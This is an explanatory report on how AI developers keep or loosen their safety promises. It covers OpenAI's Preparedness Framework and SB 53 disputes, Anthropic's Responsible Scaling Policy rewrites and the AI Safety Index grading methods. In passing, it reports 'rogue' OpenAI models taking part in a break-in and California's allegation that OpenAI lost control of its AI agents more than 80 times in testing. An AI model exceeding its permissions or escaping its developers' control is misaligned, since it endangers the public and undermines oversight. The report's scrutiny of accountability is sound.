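Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought the models had met the threshold. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but said "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than those the models used. OpenAI did not say whether the models had met the threshold. It said a review was under way and promised a technical report.

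OpenAI gave a partial answer in August. It rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and said it could not rule out Critical for an upcoming model, Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the incident, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It released Astra in early September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

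Only OpenAI has the details needed to judge whether this sequence broke the promise. The halt was to last until OpenAI had *specified* adequate safeguards, so writing a standard might be enough to end it. An assessor would need to know when OpenAI first suspected a Critical ability, which training it paused, and when it finished the standard. Pausing some training for two weeks is a real sacrifice, but it may not be the halt that the framework describes.

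### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The company promised to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the next three major releases, a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and Astra, contained no tiers.

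The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. The system cards included ratings under the Preparedness Framework, but according to The Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, so the ratings cannot substitute for a loss-of-control assessment.

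This complaint is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the system cards. It is less clear whether OpenAI skipped the assessments or made them without publishing the results. An assessor should therefore score the promise to assess separately from the promise to publish.

### How a weaker promise can raise the score

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while dealing with a model that might be Critical under it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons for this, but it makes follow-through harder to measure, because a company can improve its score by changing the promise.

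Suppose a company promises to test its best model every three months, but in 2025 it tests only in June and December. At the start of 2026 it changes the promised interval to six months, and again tests in June and December.

| Year | Interval in force | Tests done on time | Score on current wording | Score on original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Three months | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
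| 2026 | Six months | 2 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The company did the same thing in both years, but its score on the current wording doubled. Deleting a broken promise also raises the score. A company that keeps eight of its ten promises scores 80%, and if it deletes the two it broke, it scores 100%.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a three-month cycle encouraged rushed ones.

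In another lapse, tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the old policy required. Anthropic said its methods could not support confident predictions of that kind, and the new version replaced the requirement with a more general one. Both explanations are believable, and outsiders might never have learned of a three-day delay if Anthropic had not reported it. But both times, Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule it had missed. Stelling and colleagues later gave the version with the looser testing interval 100% for testing frequency.

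### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The most disputed change was to its promise to pause. The first version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, language that version 3.0 dropped.

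The table shows the main changes to the commitments, based on GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied a pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | Promises a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against state-level thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
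| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher, with a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks | One threshold, at two years of past progress in a single year, with no promise of a written case |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would still delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither situation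 includes a close race in which some competitors are careless, which may be the most likely case.

Anthropic also added some commitments. It introduced its regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so would cost no more than it cost the competitor. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and added a category to the policy for sabotage by AI systems.

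#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers. If one company paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results were a weak argument for action.

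Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the top level in RAND's security scale is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

Another reason, GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any if-then rule has this serious weakness when the company that bears the cost also decides whether the condition has been met.

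#### The criticism

GovAI's reviewers worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. On balance, they came to see the update more favourably because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not keep. The Future of Life Institute instead urged Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments".

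The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Whether it did depends partly on what the old policy promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and called the change "massive".

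The older versions partly support each side. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, broadened this into the exception that Stelling and colleagues marked down, which applied when rivals were less careful. The 2026 rewrite removed a promise that was nearly unconditional in the first version but already had a large exception in the second, in a footnote that many readers missed.

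### Scoring against both wordings

The simplest remedy is to publish two scores, one for whether the company does what its framework now promises and one for whether it has done what the framework originally promised. The assessor has to state which version counts as the original, because in Anthropic's case the choice between the 2023 and 2024 versions changes the result.

A gap between the scores should prompt questions but not automatically count as a breach. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs, and some of its rules later proved unsuitable. In 2024, for example, it stopped using a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the capability level it had chosen did not call for them. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance,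 which could miss new risks. Holding a company to rules like these would penalise it for learning and encourage other companies to keep their first promises vague.

The date of a revision helps to show whether the company was responding to new knowledge or to a burden it would soon face. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users getting around a model's safeguards than from employees stealing the weights.

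The 2026 rewrite also came when a model was close to a threshold. On 10 February Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the model's sabotage risks before the threshold required one, so it had not simply avoided the work. Still, someone who read only the current policy would not know that Anthropic had removed a requirement that was about to apply.

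Revisions can also strengthen some promises and weaken others. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. An assessor could log each change with its date, its stated reason, and whether it made the promise stronger or weaker. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping the old versions online and marking the edits in most of the recent ones.

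A company can also drop a promise from one document and restore it in another. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation was one of the four dangers in its Frontier Governance Framework. An assessor who followed only the Preparedness Framework would have missed this.

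### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Several laws now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, as Fortune reports. Each must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

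SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes into its framework. Johnston describes the minimum as adopting a plan the company chooses, being honest about it and changing it as needed. The law therefore does much more to make companies follow their frameworks than to make those frameworks good, and it does not stop a company from weakening a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient.

The European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to have a similar policy since August 2025. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes the duties, including reports to accompany the framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

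#### Two documents instead of one

The law covers only some of the promises that developers make, and OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for legal compliance. In February 2026, Fortune described OpenAI's safety commitments, including those in the Preparedness Framework, as legally binding under SB 53. In July, two months after OpenAI published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, the same reporter called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate framework to meet its legal duties.

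A company can have ordinary reasons for keeping separate voluntary and legal documents, since laws define risks in their own terms and differ from place to place. But it could also keep its boldest promises in the voluntary document and put only easily kept ones in the legal document. An assessor should record which document contains each promise, because the consequences of a breach can be very different depending on the document.

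#### What the law adds to the evidence

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for a false statement about compliance, so its assurances are somewhat more credible than when it risked only embarrassment. The law also creates dated records of incidents. A company generally has 15 days to tell California regulators about unauthorised access or loss of control that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to the state, so the public and the victims may still have to wait to learn what happened.

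Investigators can also demand documents that a researcher could only request. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) during an investigation that began with the Hugging Face incident. The state sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, and states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published six incident reports in September, though the two counts may use different definitions.

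These are the state's allegations, and no court has tested them yet. The complaint also shows the limits of a subpoena. The state says OpenAI had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight that it did not provide. If the court accepts this argument, a company could face penalties for breaking a safety promise, even one made in a voluntary document.

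## Combining indicators into a company grade

To compare companies on dozens of indicators, researchers combine the results into one score or grade, which means deciding how much each indicator counts. Assessors of AI companies either count yes-or-no points, add up weighted criteria, or average the grades of a panel of experts.

### Points, weights and panels

Wang and colleagues counted points in their study of the White House commitments. Each indicator has a value x, which is 1 if the company satisfied it and 0 if not. With n indicators, the formula is:

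score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, so its score is 25 ÷ 30, or 83.3%.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used a weighted sum, which allows partial credit and lets some criteria count more than others. Each of their 65 criteria has a score s between 0 and 100% and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

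score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The researchers set the weights by judging how much each criterion matters for managing risk. Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's score is 0.25 × 26 + 0.25 × 21 + 0.25 × 41 + 0.25 × 49 = 34.25%, or 34% after rounding.

Counting points is also a weighted sum, with every indicator weighted 1/n. Treating indicators equally is therefore still a choice of weights, and it makes a subject's weight depend on how many indicators the researchers wrote about it. The White House text goes into detail on public reporting, so that commitment has seven indicators and 23% of the total, while the commitment to encourage outside reports of flaws has two indicators and 7%.

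Experts on a panel read the evidence for a group of related indicators and give the whole group a letter grade. The organiser converts the letters into numbers and averages them. This method suits questions that are hard to put on a checklist, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very capable AI. But no formula connects the evidence to the grade, so readers can't recalculate it with their own weights. They can with the other two methods, because Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues published every score.

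### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the main example of a panel grade. The first edition appeared in November 2024 and the fourth, called Summer 2026, in July 2026. On 2 December the institute still listed the summer edition on its home page as current.

The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, plus Mistral from France and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China. (Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI, one of the Seoul signatories.) The Institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model ability, and also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It left out Microsoft and Amazon, which did fairly well in the White House study.

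The Index has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
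| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary agreements, incident reports, positions on AI laws |

Only a few of the indicators concern promises to governments, such as the Seoul commitments and the G7 code. The Index therefore measures safety practice in general, and a company can get a low grade without breaking a commitment. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments.

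The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents and test results. Unlike the White House study, it also used press reports, including investigative journalism about practices that companies had not disclosed. On 20 April, the Institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey, mostly about topics on which they publish little, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

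#### How the panel grades

The seven reviewers are the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator in them should count. The Future of Life Institute asked them to grade against a fixed standard rather than rank the companies against one another.

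An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A− as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company C+, B− and B in one domain, its score there would be (2.3 + 2.7 + 3.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.67. The published results imply that each letter's value is the minimum score for that grade, so 2.67 is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7.

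Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so an indicator usually counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each one on existential safety would count for 4.2% of the overall grade and each one on information sharing for 1.7%.

### The grades of summer 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
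|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
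| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic led in five domains. OpenAI led narrowly in risk assessment, where reviewers liked the range of its tests and its work with outside testers. The Future of Life Institute still found large gaps in risk assessment. No company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and those testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

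The companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety. Only Anthropic published both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. On existential safety, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies. Those companies scored above the rest mainly for their research and support of outside researchers.

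Reviewers gave some credit in the safety frameworks domain to companies that had signed safety commitments but published no framework. This credit makes little sense in a measure of promise-keeping. Z.ai hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul, and this is a broken promise only because Z.ai signed the commitment. The credit may be reasonable in a grade for general attitude, although one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

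### Changes since the winter edition

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025. It used evidence up to 8 November and did not include Mistral.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | Both times |
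| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | Both times |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | Winter only |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | Summer only |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 | Neither time |

OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell by 0.03 points, because the boundary between the grades is at 2.3. The letters therefore exaggerate some small changes, and the numerical scores are a better guide to the trend. The text of the summer edition still calls OpenAI's grade a C+ in one place.

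The method also changed slightly. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two under current harms, on serious incidents and military use. It added a survey question and asked companies for more detail about their financial and other ties to outside evaluators. It also gave reviewers a summary of new American state laws as background. Two of the eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left the panel, and Trager joined.

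On a panel this small, replacing one member can move a company's score as much as a change in its conduct. Suppose five people grade every domain, and one is replaced by someone who grades a full letter lower. Every domain score and the overall score then fall by 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Four of the eight changes in the table are smaller than that, including those of the top three companies, so it is safest to treat those four scores as unchanged.

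The drops in xAI's and DeepSeek's grades look too large for this explanation. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition, which may partly explain its drop. Meta answered this time, and its grade rose. xAI's drop and Meta's rise could each reflect a real change in safety work, a change in disclosure, or both.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, although in February the company had weakened its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that the change "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others admired the detail of the new policy, including its definitions and its provisions for outside review. A panel grading the current document can reward its detail and still condemn what the company removed, but the average shows only the net result.

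### Weighting the White House commitments equally

The White House study gives each indicator equal weight, but giving each commitment equal weight would be just as reasonable. The recalculation below uses the per-commitment scores that Wang and colleagues published for the four highest-scoring companies. Scores are percentages, and the numbers in brackets show how many indicators each commitment has.

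| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming (3) | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 2. Information sharing (4) | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 3. Model weight security (3) | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws (2) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 5. Marks on AI-made content (4) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6. Public reporting (7) | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 |
| 7. Research on societal risks (4) | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
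| 8. Large public problems (3) | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| **Score with equal indicators** | **83.3** | **80.0** | **76.7** | **73.3** |
| **Score with equal commitments** | **85.0** | **77.1** | **72.2** | **73.5** |

OpenAI's new score is (100 + 100 + 67 + 100 + 100 + 71 + 75 + 67) ÷ 8 = 85.0.

Microsoft overtakes Google if each commitment, rather than each indicator, gets equal weight. Google earned one more point than Microsoft in each of three commitments (red-teaming, public reporting and societal research), while Microsoft earned one more in each of two (weight security and outside reports). Google is therefore ahead when indicators have equal weight. When commitments have equal weight, a point for outside reports adds 6.25 percentage points to a company's grade, because only two points are available, while a point for public reporting adds 1.8. Microsoft's two extra points then add more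 to its grade than Google's three add to Google's.

Which company ranks first also depends on whether the grade includes the eighth commitment, on large public problems, which has little to do with safety. Anthropic scored zero on it. Without it, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 88.9% to 85.2% when indicators are weighted equally, and by 88.1% to 87.6% when commitments are weighted equally.

The White House listed eight commitments without indicating which mattered most, so none of these weightings is the correct one. A reader worried about theft could reasonably make the security of model weights count for half the grade. If a small, reasonable change in the weighting changes the ranking, the ranking doesn't show that one company behaves better than another. The finding that all four companies score above 70% under either weighting in the table is more reliable than their order.

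### The same companies in three studies

The table ranks the four companies that appear in all three of the White House study, the framework study and the Index against each other. The framework scores come from the study's revised text, where some companies score a point lower than in its full score table.

| | White House study | Framework study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Public evidence of keeping eight promises | Content of the written framework | Safety practice in six domains |
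| Evidence up to | December 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2nd (80.0%) | 1st (34%) | 1st (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 1st (83.3%) | 2nd (33%) | 2nd (2.28) |
| Google | 3rd (76.7%) | 4th (20%) | 3rd (2.01) |
| Meta | 4th (66.7%) | 3rd (21%) | 4th (1.32) |

All three studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and Meta, but the order within each pair varies between studies. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the White House study depends on the commitment to work on large public problems, and neither of the other studies includes a similar commitment.

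Companies' scores differ between studies far more than their rankings do. Google scored 77% in one study but 20% in the framework study, mostly because the latter's standards were much more demanding.

Stelling and colleagues rank Meta above Google DeepMind, unlike other assessments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their scoring only explicit commitments in the companies' frameworks, while other assessments also credit research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

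This explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The winter edition of the Index graded safety frameworks separately, used the same organisation's indicators, and stopped collecting evidence within weeks of the framework study. Its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. Since the subject and date were nearly the same, much of the difference must come from who judged and the weights they chose. Reviewers who know a company's other work may also find it hard to grade its safety framework separately.

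Dates matter most for Anthropic. It came first in both the framework study and the summer Index, but it replaced its policy in between, so it was judged on substantially different promises each time.

The studies also omit different things. The White House study scored companies on protecting model weights, while the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade their spending on this protection because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore neglect its defences against theft without necessarily lowering its grade from the institute.

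### Disagreement among reviewers

A panel's average can hide how much its members disagree. A domain score of 2.0 could come from two reviewers who both gave a C, or from one who gave an A and another who gave an F. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell these cases apart. Reviewers differed about governance at companies that publish little. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

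The Institute says specialists should be free to emphasise what they think matters most, but acknowledges that this conflicts with consistency and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Reviewers were also able to explain their grades in writing, and the report quotes many of their comments. Confidentiality may help them to be frank about companies whose staff they meet at conferences. But the Institute could preserve confidentiality and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, which would show readers where the panel was divided.

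Written rules reduce disagreement without removing it, but the White House study at least published how often its two scorers differed.

### An index from a campaigning organisation

The Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios noted that several reviewers share its concerns. Revanur's organisation, Encode, also takes sides in disputes about AI companies, including the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Institute says it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest. That may be true of financial conflicts, but a panel with more reviewers who doubt these risks might have graded differently.

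Companies get credit on two indicators for cooperating with the Institute itself. The first is whether a company endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This is a poor measure of conduct, because a company can have good safety practices and still reject the ban. The second indicator, whether the company answered the survey, is easier to justify because the survey brings out information that the public would not otherwise get.

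Neither can have much effect on the ranking. If reviewers weigh the ten information-sharing indicators equally, full marks on one of them add 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07 to the overall score, and first and last place are 2.33 apart. But 0.07 can change the letter grade of a company near a boundary. xAI missed a D− by 0.05, so by this arithmetic answering the survey might have raised its grade from an F to a D−.

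The existential safety domain matters more. The Institute included it because it considers planning for existential risks urgent, though it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover them. Leaving the domain out would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B−. The industry would look better overall, but the ranking would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places.

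Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, and can add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards. It doesn't apply to whistleblowing policies, or to the safety framework that Mistral promised at Seoul but has not published. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish the weights of many models, yet both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

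### What rankings and averages hide

A ranking always puts one company first, even if every company is dangerous. After independent experts gave Anthropic a C+ in the summer edition, the journalist Nihal Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described it as the safest AI company in the world according to those experts.

Grading against a fixed standard partly solves this problem, since all nine companies can fail. Three did, and the highest grade for existential safety was a D+. But the standard stays fixed only if reviewers keep interpreting it the same way. If they expect more of companies as models become more powerful, a company may have to improve just to keep the same grade. Otherwise, it may keep its grade without improving its safeguards, even though the danger has grown.

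A good grade also does not establish that a product is safe. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

Another weakness of all three methods is that a strength in one area makes up for a failure in another. Krishan's article was about such a case. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. The company still received the highest grade of the nine companies for current harms, the domain that covers military use, partly because its models did well on public safety tests.

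The Index publishes domain grades as well as an overall grade, so readers can see that Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. But the Minab case shows that even a domain can be too broad. Nine indicators contribute to the current harms grade, and reviewers don't grade them separately.

The overall grade could instead equal the lowest domain grade, on the reasoning that openness about a danger doesn't control it. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. This rule makes serious failures obvious, but it gives the same grade to Meta, which has a framework and tests its models, and Mistral, which failed five domains. Publishing both the average and the lowest grade would show serious failures while preserving the differences between companies.

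### Working to the indicators

The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", to counter the commercial pressure to neglect safety. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He cited the rise in participation as evidence that they care about their grades.

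The danger is that companies will improve whatever earns marks and neglect the rest. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, require little more than a document. Others require much more effort, such as the recommendations that xAI build a substantial safety team and that Anthropic reverse its change to the pause commitment.

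Working to an indicator does no harm if the indicator is itself what matters. A published whistleblowing policy, for example, helps an employee who discovers a hidden danger. It becomes a problem when a company can produce a document much more easily than it can do what the document describes. Reviewers found that Alibaba, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI did not treat whistleblowers in line with their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it.

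This showed up in the Index because it has one indicator for the quality of the policy and another for the company's record. Scoring both a company's policy and its conduct is probably the best defence against companies that tailor their behaviour to the indicators, though it depends on someone reporting the conduct. Changing the indicators often would also make them harder to exploit, but it would ruin comparisons between editions, and the Institute has chosen to keep the indicators largely stable.

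Some evidence suggests that an index can be useful even if companies don't respond to it. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index, in which the group Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on respect for their users' rights. Kogen reviewed the group's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. She found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could adapt to their own campaigns.

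## Self-reports, public documents and audits as evidence

Studies that grade AI companies get most of their evidence from the companies themselves, but companies control some kinds of evidence much more than others. A company writes its own progress report, while an auditor who interviews staff and reads internal records may find things the company would rather leave out. The table starts with the evidence a company controls most.

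| Source | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | What the company claimed on a given date | The company picks the topics and can omit its failures |
| Answers to an outsider's questions | Its position on a subject it did not choose | It can answer a different question |
| Public documents read by outsiders | Whether a promised document exists, and its contents | Staff may not do what the document describes |
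| Tests by outside evaluators | How one version of a model behaved in the test | Other versions may behave differently |
| Audits with access to staff and records | Whether the company did what it claims | The auditor may depend on the company or see an unrepresentative sample |

### What companies report about themselves

The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency. The code lists eleven actions, eight of which largely overlap with the eight White House commitments, from testing models to working on climate change. The other three are to adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, to support international technical standards, and to protect personal data and intellectual property. Companies are to act in proportion to the risks, and several actions apply only "where appropriate", so they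 have at least as much discretion as under the Seoul commitments.

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor how companies were applying the G7's AI code of conduct, according to the UK government (2024). In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe their practices in seven areas: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers, but this is much less than monitoring in the usual sense. Listing a company is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

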